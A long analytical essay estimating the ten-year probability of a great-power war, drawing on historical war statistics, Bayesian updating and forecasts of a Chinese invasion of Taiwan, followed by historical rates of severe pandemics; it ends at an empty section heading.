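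Braumoeller looked at more kinds of evidence, including how often states use force against each other and how deadly wars are. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but no downward trend over the past 200 years in how often wars happen or how deadly they are. He estimated that a conflict with over 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to its combatants as the First World War. Assuming 50 wars a century, he put the chance of a war that kills over 1% of the world's population in battle at 13% a century, which is about 1.4% a decade.

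That calculation assumes that any war can grow to any size. Clare objects that a border dispute between Belize and Guatemala could not escalate as far as one between China and India. Great powers can do far more damage, but nuclear-armed ones also have more reason to stop early. Braumoeller's escalation odds average over mostly small states, so they are weak evidence about what would happen after a clash between American and Chinese ships.

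Both Braumoeller and Clauset used the Correlates of War data. Spagat and colleagues argue that the dataset's narrow rules on statehood and its late start make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was, and so make a decline in war harder to find. The dataset lists no interstate wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913.

### The case for a decline

Spagat and van Weezel changed three things in Clauset's test. They measured war sizes in deaths per 100,000 of the world's population, moved the dividing line from 1945 to 1950, and added civil wars. The first two changes made the no-change hypothesis look less plausible, but not enough to reject it formally. With all three changes, they could reject it at the usual threshold in both datasets they tried.

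Dividing war deaths by the world's population nearly always produces a decline, because the population has grown so much. Clauset objects that this assumes every person contributes equally to every war, so that doubling the population of Canada would increase the violence of a war in Yemen. Deaths per 100,000 are still the right measure of an average person's risk of dying in battle, and *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds some evidence that this risk fell from 1947 onwards. Spagat and colleagues report that study's probability of a fall as at least 66%. But neither total deaths nor deaths per 100,000 measure how often great powers fight.

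Two groups of statisticians avoided picking a date in advance by using change-point analysis, which searches a series for the point where one statistical description stops fitting and another fits better. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, applied it to the same 95 interstate wars as Clauset. They modelled all the war sizes, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the extreme ones, and found 1950 to be the most likely date of a change to less deadly wars. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

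Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, first tested whether changepoint methods work on heavy-tailed data. They generated artificial series of war sizes with breaks at known places and ran many methods on them. Most methods found breaks that did not exist. The best results came from running one method with two different penalties for adding breaks and trusting only the breaks that both versions found. On real data, this approach found breaks around 1910 and 1950, and less certain ones around the 1830s and 1994. It found none in a set of wars between non-state groups, which suggests that it does not find breaks everywhere.

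The breaks at 1910 and 1950 fit Pinker's view less well than they seem to. They show that the years of the world wars were unusually deadly, but the peace since then could be a return to something like the nineteenth century, when great powers still fought each other several times. Fagan and colleagues also say their method detects only abrupt changes, so it could not have found the slow, centuries-long decline that Pinker describes.

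Most of these studies are about how deadly wars are. *After the Hemoclysm* is about how often they start, which a forecaster needs to know to estimate the chance of a war in the next decade. Its data come from Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. Each war on the list caused at least 500 battlefield deaths, but the combatants did not have to be recognised states. Spagat and colleagues found that the rate at which wars start fell sharply after 1950. The fall was also clear among wars above the median size, and clearer still when they measured size relative to world population. They then calculated the probability of a decline from a wide range of starting beliefs, and a decline was likely under nearly all of them.

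This is the best statistical evidence for a decline, since the dataset is more complete and measures frequency directly, but it leaves out purely guerrilla wars, and most of the wars it lists were not between great powers. Political scientists Tanisha Fazal and Paul Poast also point out that better military medicine now saves many soldiers who would once have died, so a war that would have passed a death threshold in 1850 might not pass it today. Spagat and colleagues reply that saving lives is part of the decline. That answer works for deaths, but a count of how often states fight should still include wars in which better medicine kept deaths below the threshold.

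Great-power wars alone give similar evidence. With linked wars merged, the Correlates of War data include seven between 1816 and 1945, or 5.4% a year. If that rate had continued, the chance of at most one war in the 81 years from 1946 to 2026 would have been about 7%, or about 12% after allowing for the uncertainty in a rate estimated from only seven wars. If the Korean War doesn't count as a great-power war, the chance of having none is 1%, or 3% after allowing for the same uncertainty. These numbers favour a decline, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the quiet period was chosen to start right after the worst war in history.

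### Why the rate might have fallen

A decline would be easier to believe if there were an explanation for it, and the most plausible one is nuclear deterrence. A war between nuclear-armed states could destroy both, so their leaders have a strong reason to avoid it. India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999, but no nuclear-armed states have fought a large one. Deterrence also applies to the pairs of countries that matter most for great-power war, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and now the United States and China.

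*Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* disputes the idea that nuclear weapons alone kept the peace after 1945, as it found that great-power wars in western Europe had become rarer well before then. If something else had already made France and Germany less likely to fight, nuclear weapons explain less of the peace that followed. However, a trend among France, Britain and Germany is weak evidence about the United States and China.

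Spagat and colleagues offer a more specific explanation of why 1950 might have been a turning point. Before the Korean War, American planners had hardly considered fighting a limited war against another major power. During the war, each side tried to take the other's half of the peninsula and failed with heavy losses. According to the historical work Spagat and colleagues review, American policymakers then moved from thinking about winning a nuclear war towards accepting coexistence with the Soviet Union and China. The superpowers still built enormous arsenals and backed opposite sides in wars around the world, but they took more care to avoid fighting each other. If this is right, the peace depends on leaders remembering the lesson of Korea and may not be permanent.

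Trade makes war more expensive, and the value of world exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated in 2003 that growing trade had reduced the chance of conflict between the United States and China by 27%. Even if that estimate is right, the effect is too small to explain a fall of half or more. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examined a study that had linked trade ties to fewer armed disputes. It looked at wars instead of disputes and found no effect, though wars are so rare that a real effect might not show up. Trade was also at a record high just before the First World War.

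The political scientist John Mueller has argued that norms have made war less likely because people increasingly see it as stupid and illegitimate. But great powers have kept invading weaker countries, most obviously Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2022. Democracies almost never fight each other, but the Soviet Union was not a democracy and neither is China. Norms and democracy probably help explain peace within Europe and North America. Braumoeller thinks such groups of like-minded states keep peace among their members but increase the chance of war with rival groups.

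Deterrence seems to be the strongest reason to think the risk is lower now than in 1900, and it depends on leaders making few mistakes. Clare suggests that technology may have made great-power war rarer but deadlier, so its probability could fall without much change in the expected harm.

### Two possible rates and 81 quiet years

To test the constant-rate view, Clare takes the historical average as two great-power wars a century, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the chance of going 77 years without one, from 1945 to 2022, is 0.98 to the power 77, or 21%. For the 81 years to 2026, it is 19%, or 23% if the count starts after the Korean armistice of 1953.

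Two wars a century matches the frequency of Levy's general wars, not that of his much longer list of all great-power wars. The 2% rate therefore describes wars on the scale of the Napoleonic or world wars, so it makes sense to leave out Korea.

We can do more than test a single rate. Suppose the true rate is either 2% a year, as in the past, or 0.5%, as it might be if deterrence and other changes had cut the risk by three quarters. Suppose also that, before looking at the post-war record, we thought the two rates equally likely. The 81 quiet years have a 19.5% chance under the higher rate and a 66.6% chance under the lower one. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting weight by the chance of what happened and then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

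weight on 2% = (0.5 × 0.195) / (0.5 × 0.195 + 0.5 × 0.666) = 23%

The other 77% goes to the lower rate. Over the next ten years, a rate of 2% gives an 18.3% chance of war and a rate of 0.5% gives 4.9%. Weighted together:

0.23 × 18.3% + 0.77 × 4.9% = 8%

Without the post-war record, the same two rates would have given about 12%. The table shows how the result changes with other starting beliefs, and if Korea counts as one war in the 81 years.

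| Starting belief | Ten-year probability, no war since 1945 | Ten-year probability, Korea counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 0.5% equally likely | 8% | 12% |
| 80% weight on 2%, 20% on 0.5% | 12% | 16% |
| 20% weight on 2%, 80% on 0.5% | 6% | 8% |
| 4% and 0.5% equally likely | 6% | 14% |
| 2% and 0.1% equally likely | 4% | 15% |

Counting Korea as a great-power war matters most when the lower rate is very low. At a rate of 0.1% a year, we would expect one war every thousand years, so a single war since 1945 is strong evidence against that rate.

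The starting beliefs are the weak point of this method. People choose them already knowing that no world war has happened since 1945, which probably leads them to put some weight on a lower rate. Updating on the quiet years then counts the same evidence twice. Starting with more weight on the higher rate, as in the second row, can offset this.

The best estimate for any war with great powers on both sides is 12% to 14% over ten years, since the Korean War should count and the historical rate is closer to 4%. For a war on the scale of the world wars, 8% is more suitable. A limited war between the United States and China would count only towards the 12% to 14%.

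### Would anyone be left to count?

One objection to using quiet years as evidence at all is that nobody would be here to record a nuclear war that had killed everyone. Anyone who looks back will therefore see no such war, however high the risk was. The Cold War may have been much more dangerous than its outcome suggests.

The objection is correct for wars that leave no survivors, but few great-power wars would be that deadly. If every great-power war killed everyone, the 81 years without one would not be evidence about the rate, and the estimate from the two equally likely rates would stay at 12%. If a war would have halved the number of people alive today, the correction would raise the estimate only from 8% to 9%. Some philosophers reject even this correction, arguing that a safer world has more people in it on average, so our existence is evidence for the lower rate, which exactly cancels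 the effect.

Near misses are useful evidence because people survive to count them. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it. The U-2 left Soviet airspace before the fighters met. Incidents like this are a reason to doubt that the rate of great-power war was ever close to zero, but we don't know how often near misses lead to war.

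### Clare's estimates and the replies

Clare began with 65% confidence in a constant 2% annual risk of great-power war and 35% confidence in a risk 80% lower. After accounting for 77 years without such a war, he shifted those weights to about 35% and 65%, and estimated a 45% chance of a great-power war before 2100. The same numbers imply about a 9% chance in the first ten years. He put the chance of a war as bad as the Second World War or worse at about 10%, and the chance of one that causes human extinction at about 1%.

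In the later profile for 80,000 Hours, he gives about a one-in-three chance of a great-power war before 2050 and says that anything from 10% to 50% is reasonable. Over roughly 30 years, that is about 13% a decade, with a range of about 3% to 21%. The profile relies on past frequencies, forecasts and current tensions, including competition over AI between the United States and China.

Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety discussed his original numbers and put the chance of a great-power war this century at 23.5%, about half his figure. That is about 3% a decade. One of their reasons was that nuclear weapons have changed the incentives. They gave a 25% chance to a war as bad as the Second World War. This can be higher than their first number only if such a war could happen without great powers on both sides, and they were unsure whether the question allowed that.

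They also thought extinction was about ten times less likely than Clare did, because a power law fitted to past wars probably stops holding long before deaths reach the whole world population. *Can a war cause human extinction?* addresses the same problem by modelling annual war deaths as a share of the world's population. Clare replied in a comment that international relations researchers rarely measure war this way, and that about a third of the Correlates of War data comes from before 1900, when a war across several continents was hardly possible. This dispute has very little bearing on the chance of an interruption in the next ten years, though it matters a great deal for extinction risk.

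Another reader objected that both of Clare's rates ignore the state of the world. War looks more likely when the two strongest countries are rivals with a specific territory to fight over than it did in 2000, so the rate should rise and fall with tensions. Clare agreed that forecasts should take such conditions into account. Forecasters on Metaculus, who can do this, gave a 25% chance in March 2023 of a great-power war by 2031, or about 30% over ten years. But the question defined great-power war loosely, counting a war between any two of the ten countries with the largest military budgets.

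## What probability do forecasters give to a war over Taiwan?

Taiwan matters to AI because TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, makes over 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A war there could become a great-power war because China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, while the United States arms Taiwan and might fight to defend it.

The record since 1945 suggests a 12% to 14% chance of a great-power war over ten years, whoever the rivals are. Forecasters estimating the chance of a war over Taiwan can take account of today's rivalry. Their main estimates range from 7% to 70%, mostly because they were answering different questions.

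### What each forecast counts

casens (2022), in *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, asked users of Metaculus for the chance of an invasion before each of several dates. By November 2025, 886 people had answered, and they gave 10% to an invasion before 2028. For later dates the most recent figures are from July 2025, when Metaculus users gave 30% before 2030 and 41% before 2035. The definition of an invasion appears in a companion question, Metaculus' *US Response If China Invades Taiwan 2035*. Either the Associated Press and the New York Times must both report a full-scale invasion, or China must deploy at least 1,000 soldiers to Taiwan in order to bring the main island under its rule.

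A blockade would not meet that definition. In November 2025, the 90 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) gave a 40% chance of one before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2035.

In July 2026, a contract on China invading Taiwan by the end of 2027 was priced at 13 cents on the betting site Polymarket, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*. The contract pays one dollar if the invasion happens, so the price can be read as a 13% probability. Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* gives the rule for a similar contract with an earlier deadline, and the 2027 contract probably uses the same rule. China must begin an offensive to control any part of the territory that Taiwan governs, including small inhabited islands but not uninhabited ones.

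On Manifold, where people bet with play money, 24 traders put the probability at 7% in *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027*. The question defines an invasion as a large, sustained operation with landings from the sea or air, or an occupation. *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2025), on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, has a much lower threshold, counting a clash if two members of the Chinese and Taiwanese forces die in total.

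To compare forecasts with different deadlines, we can convert each to an annual rate. Solving the window formula for the rate gives r = −ln(1 − P)/t, where P is the forecast probability and t is the number of years from the forecast to the deadline. For example, a 30% probability over the four and a half years from July 2025 to the start of 2030 gives 0.357/4.5, or about 8% a year. A dash in the table means there is no published count of forecasters or no date from which to calculate a rate.

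| Event | Source | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion | casens, on Metaculus | November 2025 | 886 | 10% before 2028 | 5% |
| Full-scale invasion | Metaculus | July 2025 | – | 30% before 2030 | 8% |
| Full-scale invasion | Metaculus | July 2025 | – | 41% before 2035 | 6% |
| Full-scale blockade | Metaculus | November 2025 | 90 | 40% before 2030 | 12% |
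| Full-scale blockade | Metaculus | November 2025 | 90 | 70% before 2035 | 13% |
| Attack to take any inhabited territory | Polymarket, from Orrery | July 2026 | – | 13% by end of 2027 | 10% |
| Large landing or occupation | Manifold | undated | 24 | 7% before 2027 | – |
| Clash killing two personnel | Good Judgment Open | January 2026 | – | 16% before October 2026 | 25% |

Surveys of specialists usually ask about vaguer events. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow 2024) reviewed forecasts and scenarios from 2013 to 2023. Many experts thought China would probably use some kind of force against Taiwan within ten years, though not necessarily by invading, while forecasters rated the overall risk of war as low. A December 2025 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted on Improve the News, a site that collects public predictions, put the chance of a "cross-strait crisis"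 in 2026 at 50% or more. A crisis could be a few weeks of threatening military exercises, so this estimate is compatible with a 5% annual chance of invasion.

### Do the forecasts agree?

Forecasts of a full-scale invasion before 2028 nearly agree. The chance on Metaculus was 10% in November 2025. If the risk stayed at 5% a year, that chance would have fallen to about 7% by July 2026, compared with 13% on Polymarket.

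Part of that gap comes from the cost of tying up money. A trader who thinks China won't invade can pay 87 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if they're right, but only at the end of 2027, almost a year and a half away. If the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, and Polymarket paid no interest on the stake, the contract would be worth buying only if the chance of invasion were below about 8%. A trader who wanted a 10% annual return would not buy even if invasion were impossible. Such traders have no reason to push the price of a bet on invasion below 13 cents, so long-shot contracts with distant deadlines tend to stay too expensive.

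After this correction the two sites are about a point apart, at 7% and 8%. The match is partly luck. Polymarket's rule also counts China seizing only a small island, so its probability should be higher by the chance of that happening.

There are fewer long-range forecasts to compare. The July 2025 forecasts imply a rate of about 9% a year until 2028, 7% a year in 2028 and 2029, and 3% a year from 2030 to 2034, so the crowd thought the danger was concentrated in the next few years. A Metaculus question with a lower threshold, *Will armed conflict between the Republic of China (Taiwan)*, had a forecast of 67% in January 2025 for at least 100 deaths before 2050, which implies a similar long-run rate of between 4% and 5% a year.

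The forecast probability of an invasion before 2028 then fell from 20% in July to 15% in September, when casens had 858 forecasters, and 10% in November. Part of the fall came from having less time left before 2028, but the implied annual rate also dropped from 9% to 5%.

In July 2025, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks, put the chance of an invasion by 2027 at 11.5% if Japan said it would not intervene, and at 22% if President Trump or his defence secretary said the United States would not. The 11.5% chance works out at 8% a year if "by 2027" means by the start of that year, and 5% if it means by the end. Either way, Sentinel's forecasters were probably more sceptical than the Metaculus crowd, which at about the same time gave a 20% chance before 2028 without assuming that any country had ruled out intervening.

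The blockade forecasts are higher than the invasion forecasts throughout, as they should be, since a blockade is easier to start and to call off. The blockade forecasts also fit Metaculus's 10% chance that China would attack or blockade Taiwan during 2026, reported in Improve the News' *Metaculus*. The 70% chance of a blockade before 2035 is much less reliable, though. In December 2024, 56 Metaculus forecasters gave a blockade a 30% chance before 2030 and a 50% chance before 2035. Within about nine months, some 30 more people had joined and the 2035 forecast had risen to 70%.

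### What American officials thought in 2026

For years, American planning centred on 2027, the hundredth anniversary of the Chinese army. In 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said that President Xi Jinping had told the army to be ready by then to invade Taiwan successfully, but that this did not mean China would attack that year.

The American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment in March 2026 concluded that China had no plan at that point to invade Taiwan in 2027 and still preferred to gain control of it without force. On 1 October, Reuters reported that the US considered an invasion unlikely before 2028, citing two current American officials, a former one and another person familiar with their thinking. The report, carried in The Straits Times as *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan as unlikely before 2028* (2026), attributes this to an anti-corruption campaign that has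 set back the Chinese army and to Beijing's wish to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election.

The same sources think the danger could increase after that election. President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party promotes a Taiwanese identity separate from China's, and Beijing may become more inclined to use force if the party wins a fourth term in a row, especially with Lai still president. One official said 2028 would then become "pretty sporty". The official also said too many pieces were not yet in place for what would be the hardest military operation since the Normandy landings.

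In a March 2026 brief for ICDS, an Estonian defence think tank, Urmas Hõbepappel sees little risk of a Chinese attack on Taiwan in 2027 or 2028, and perhaps in 2029, because of the purge in the Chinese army. In January the party accused China's highest-ranking general, Zhang Youxia, of serious violations, which left two members, one of them Xi, on the commission that commands the armed forces. Hõbepappel expects a full replacement only around the party congress in late 2027 and thinks the new commanders will then need a few years in the job.

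The best objection, which he raises himself, is that being unprepared has not always stopped China. It sent lightly armed infantry against American forces in Korea in 1950 and fought India in 1962 just after a famine. He answers that Chinese leaders saw an immediate threat in both cases. The forecast therefore depends as much on Taiwanese politics as on China's army. Taiwan's opposition leader, Cheng Li-wun, wants closer ties with the mainland, and Xi would have a reason to wait if she became president.

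*The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) argues that an imminent war is hard to reconcile with construction in Fujian, the Chinese province facing Taiwan. Fujian is building railways, industrial parks and an airport three kilometres from an island that Taiwan controls. This construction is weak evidence against an imminent war, because Russia finished the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline to Germany in September 2021 and invaded Ukraine five months later.

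The 2026 assessments change the estimated timing of the risk more clearly than its total. Like the forecasting sites, they rate an invasion before 2028 as unlikely, but they contradict the July 2025 forecasts that the annual rate would fall after 2028. McGuire and Ottinger, in *Formosa*, give another reason to expect the danger to continue into the 2030s. As India grows stronger, China will have more to fear from an attack on its southern border, so the next ten years may be its best opportunity to invade. A takeoff that ended by 2028 would mostly avoid this risk, whereas a ten-year window would contain all of it.

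### How much to trust long-range forecasts

Few people trade the longer Polymarket contract. Only about $16,400 changed hands in the day before Orrery's reading, so a few buyers could have moved the price. According to Struct, 33,872 traders had bet a total of over $25 million on the contract for the end of 2026.

Metaculus forecasters don't have to tie up money, but someone who forecasts an invasion before 2035 may wait until then to find out how well they did, so they have little reward for keeping their forecast up to date. Some forecasts on the site are hard to reconcile with each other. *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) had 575 forecasters in November 2025, who gave a probability of 15%. A similar question about war before 2050 had 60 forecasters, who also gave 15%. Both could be right only if there were no risk of war starting between 2035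 and 2050. *US Says Will Use Nukes to Defend Taiwan?* (will_aldred, 2024) has separate forecasts of the same war before 2035, depending on whether Washington has threatened to use nuclear weapons. Its 22 forecasters gave about 5% in either case, compared with 15% on the first question.

Small differences in wording could also decide who wins a bet. In March 2026, forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave a 23% chance that Taiwan would accuse China of landing military personnel on the Pratas Islands before 2027 (*Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic*, 2026). Taiwanese coast guards live on the Pratas, but no civilians do. If China seized the Pratas, Polymarket traders would have to argue about whether the islands count as inhabited, and the seizure would not count under the Metaculus rule.

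The closest test of such forecasts is the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American officials had warned of it publicly since late 2021, giving details of Russian troop movements, but several European governments doubted them and Ukraine's president urged people not to panic. Crowd forecasts rose as the warnings became more specific. An invasion across the Taiwan Strait would probably need preparations at least as visible, so crowd forecasts could also be useful in the last weeks before one. The Ukraine case is much weaker evidence about forecasts made ten years ahead, when there are no troop movements to watch.

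Ukraine also gives reason to doubt the popular argument that a war is unlikely if it would do the attacker too much harm. Many people who doubted that Russia would invade reasoned this way. They were largely right about the harm, but Russia invaded anyway. Liu makes much the same argument about China, as does the Economist Intelligence Unit, which Improve the News quotes as saying in May 2026 that the likelihood of American intervention was the biggest deterrent.

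A reasonable estimate of the chance of a full-scale invasion in the next ten years is 20%, and anything from 10% to 30% is defensible. China has not invaded the main island in the 77 years since 1949, and the formula for a record with no events gives an 11% chance over the next ten. This is probably too low, because China could not have mounted such an invasion for most of that time and is now building the ships for one. McGuire and Ottinger estimate 25%, citing those ships, China's stockpiles of minerals against sanctions, and the historic low in Taiwanese support for unification. The July 2025 crowd forecast is higher still, but its forecasters expected much of the risk to come before 2028.

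A more recent forecast suggests a higher probability, but it deserves little weight because only 19 people had contributed to it. In June 2026, Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?* gave a 41% chance of invasion before 2035 if China does not renounce force, and 10% if it does.

### From an invasion to a war between the United States and China

An invasion would become a great-power war only if another great power, most likely the United States, fought China. In October 2024, 1,260 forecasters gave a 65% chance that the United States would respond militarily to an invasion, in Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022). The response must be a physical attack by American forces on Chinese forces, infrastructure or civilians, in retaliation and within a year of the invasion, so a single missile strike would count but a cyberattack would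 not.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance of an invasion followed by American attacks:

| Estimate | Invasion | US response if China invades | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd, before 2035 | 41% | 65% | 27% |
| Crowd figures in McGuire and Ottinger, ten years | 37% | 62% | 23% |
| McGuire and Ottinger, their own, ten years | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Lower invasion estimate, ten years | 20% | 55% | 11% |

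The 65% is probably too high, because most of those forecasts date from Joe Biden's presidency, and Biden said more than once that the United States would defend Taiwan. Trump has said less and has delayed an arms package worth about $14 billion, which he calls a negotiating chip. But if an attack is more likely after 2028, the decision whether to defend Taiwan may well fall to his successor.

Another reason to lower the figure applies under any president. China is more likely to invade if it expects the United States to stay out, and Sentinel's forecasters clearly thought the risk would rise if the United States said it would stay out. The invasions that actually happen would therefore tend to be the ones in which American intervention was less likely. But China might attack American bases first to gain time, and then the United States would almost certainly fight. McGuire and Ottinger give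 this as a main reason for keeping their estimate as high as 50%.

The last step is the chance that an American attack leads to a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths, the threshold for inclusion in the historical data. Two navies fighting over an invasion fleet would probably pass that number within days, but the United States could also fire a few missiles and stop, so 80% seems about right. Multiplying the three steps, 20% × 55% × 80%, gives roughly 9% over ten years.

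A blockade could lead to war without an invasion, for example if American warships escorted cargo ships through it. If there were a 40% chance of a blockade that did not turn into an invasion, and one in twenty of those led to a direct war, blockades would add two percentage points to the chance of war. The one-in-twenty figure is a guess, but doubling it would change the total less than the disagreement over invasion does. The chance of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in the next ten years is therefore about 10%, with a plausible range of 5% to 17%.

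This lies between the two direct forecasts on Metaculus, 15% from 575 people and 5% from 22. The 15% is a little over half of the 27% that the crowd's own forecasts imply for an invasion followed by American attacks. Forecasters may think many of those attacks would not amount to a war, or may not have compared their answers.

A small part of that 10% is the chance of a nuclear war, which would be far worse than any war since 1945. McGuire and Ottinger give a 5% chance that a war between China and the United States over Taiwan would turn nuclear, mainly by accident or through uncontrolled escalation. They multiply this by the crowd's 37% chance of invasion and their own 50% chance of US intervention to get 0.9% over ten years. With their own 25% chance of invasion, the total would be 0.6%. On Metaculus, 28 forecasters gave a 1.5% chance of nuclear conflict among China, Taiwan and the United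 States before 2035.

The roughly 10% chance of a great-power war over Taiwan is most of the 12% to 14% chance that the post-war record suggests for all great-power wars. The two figures shouldn't be added, because the second already covers wars like this one. Either the present is somewhat more dangerous than the average decade since 1945, or the Taiwan forecasts are too high. The first seems more likely, because two rival great powers now have a specific territory to fight over.

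The supply of chips could stop even if the United States stayed out, so an estimate of that risk should start from the 20% for an invasion and add something for blockades.

### Russia and NATO

A war between Russia and NATO is the other obvious way great powers could fight in the next decade. The best-known assessments estimate when Russia could fight such a war, not how likely it is to start one. In February 2025 the Danish Defence Intelligence Service warned that Russia could be ready for a large war in Europe within about five years if the fighting in Ukraine stopped and NATO did not rearm.

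In 2023 Metaculus forecasters gave the equivalent of a 30% chance over ten years of a war between any two of the ten countries with the largest military budgets. Removing the 15% for a war between the United States and China leaves about 18% for all other pairs combined, including Russia against the United States, Britain, France or Germany, and China against India or Japan. This is only a rough upper limit for any of these wars, because the two forecasts were made more than two years apart and cover slightly different periods.

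Russia has fought in Ukraine for more than four years without openly attacking the NATO countries that arm its enemy, which is a reason to put the chance of a great-power war between Russia and NATO well below the ceiling, at perhaps 5% over ten years. An incursion into Estonia or Latvia would count only if American, British, French or German forces fought the Russians. If the two risks were independent, 10% for Taiwan and 5% for Russia and NATO would combine to about 14.5%. Adding a little for other pairs of great powers gives roughly 15% for a great-power war in the next ten years, slightly above the estimate from the post-war record.

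## How often does a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza occur?

Past frequencies are a better guide to pandemics than to great-power wars. Most pandemics begin when a virus passes from an animal to a person, which happens by accident and in many places. A great-power war depends on decisions by a few governments, so forecasters also have to consider current tensions. But severe pandemics have been as rare as great-power wars, and their death tolls are less certain.

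### Six pandemics since 1880

Influenza viruses and coronaviruses have caused six pandemics since 1880. The table also gives each death toll as a share of the world's population at the time and includes HIV for comparison.

| Pandemic | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1889–90 | about 1 million | 0.07% |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 20 to 100 million | 1.1% to 5.5% |
| Influenza, 1957–58 | 0.7 to 1.5 million | 0.02% to 0.05% |
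| Influenza, 1968–70 | about 1 million | 0.03% |
| Influenza, 2009–10 | 0.15 to 0.58 million | 0.002% to 0.01% |
| COVID-19, 2020–21 | 5.4 million reported, 14.8 million estimated | 0.07% to 0.19% |
| HIV, since 1981 | about 40 million | about 0.6% |

COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019. By April 2020, governments across most of the world had closed schools, offices and borders, and the world economy shrank by about 3% that year. The death toll is uncertain because many countries tested few people and registered few deaths. The World Health Organization estimated 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number predicted from earlier trends. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues report that this estimate was 2.7 times the officially reported number worldwide, 10 times in India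 and 1.1 times in the United States. They think the virus itself killed 11 to 12 million people in those two years.

The next table gives the rate at four severity thresholds over the 146 years from 1880 to 2025, with 90% intervals from the gamma distribution:

| Share of the world's population killed | Pandemics | Annual rate | Ten-year probability | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 6 | 4.1% | 34% | 16% to 51% |
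| Over 0.05% | 3 | 2.1% | 19% | 5% to 35% |
| Over 0.1% | 2 | 1.4% | 13% | 2% to 28% |
| Over 1% | 1 | 0.7% | 7% | 0.4% to 19% |

COVID-19 passes the 0.1% threshold only if unreported deaths are included. HIV also passes it, but it spread too slowly to count as a major shock. Including HIV would raise the ten-year probability from 13% to 19%. Starting in 1850 would have a smaller effect, lowering every rate by about a sixth.

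The last row depends on a single event, the 1918 influenza. One such pandemic in 146 years is too little evidence to tell whether they happen every century or every thousand years. Two groups of researchers have tried to narrow that range, one by studying hundreds of smaller epidemics and the other by simulating pandemics.

### Four centuries of epidemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that the frequencies of small and large epidemics might follow the same curve. If they do, we can use the many small epidemics to estimate how rare large ones should be.

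They collected 476 epidemics since 1600 from the historical literature, merging overlapping outbreaks of the same disease. To describe how diseases behave without effective treatment, they left out epidemics that were still active, such as HIV, and those that vaccines or drugs had ended, which in practice excluded everything after 1945. Historians have estimated the number of deaths for 182 of the remaining 395 epidemics. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people, and only the dates survive for the other 105.

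The next step was to measure each epidemic's intensity, which is the number of deaths per year as a share of the world's population:

intensity = deaths / (duration in years × world population at the start)

The estimate for the 1918 influenza uses 32 million deaths over three years in a population of just under 1.9 billion, or 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. The estimate for COVID-19 uses the 3.5 million deaths reported in its first 72 weeks, or 0.33 per thousand per year.

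They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a curve often used for the sizes of extreme events such as floods. With their estimates filled in, the share of epidemics with an intensity of at least i deaths per thousand per year is:

share = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40)

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics above the curve's starting point of 0.001 deaths per thousand people per year, or about 8,000 deaths a year in today's population. Like war sizes, epidemic intensities have a heavy tail, and the share of epidemics that reach a given intensity falls by about 80% with each tenfold increase in intensity. About one epidemic in 38 reaches the intensity of COVID-19, and about one in 285 reaches that of the 1918 influenza.

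The yearly chance of a severe pandemic also depends on how many epidemics begin that year. This number varied ninefold over the period, so the calculation doesn't assume a constant rate. If n epidemics begin in a year, the chance that all of them stay below a given intensity is (1 − share)^n, where share is the fraction of epidemics that reach that intensity. Marani and colleagues averaged this over the actual counts in each 20-year period. With three epidemics a year, the chance that at least one reaches the 1918 level is about 1%, close to their figure for the years around 1918. For 2000–2019 they found 0.25%, which implies fewer than one epidemic a year.

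Their results for today are:

| Event | Average gap (95% interval) | Annual probability | Ten-year probability | 100-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as reported | 59 years (55 to 64) | 1.7% (1.6% to 1.8%) | 16% (15% to 17%) | 82% |
| COVID-19 if eight times as deadly | 209 years (182 to 244) | 0.48% (0.41% to 0.55%) | 5% (4% to 5%) | 38% |
| 1918 influenza | 400 years (332 to 489) | 0.25% (0.20% to 0.30%) | 2.5% (2.0% to 3.0%) | 22% |

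### Where the 2% and the 38% come from

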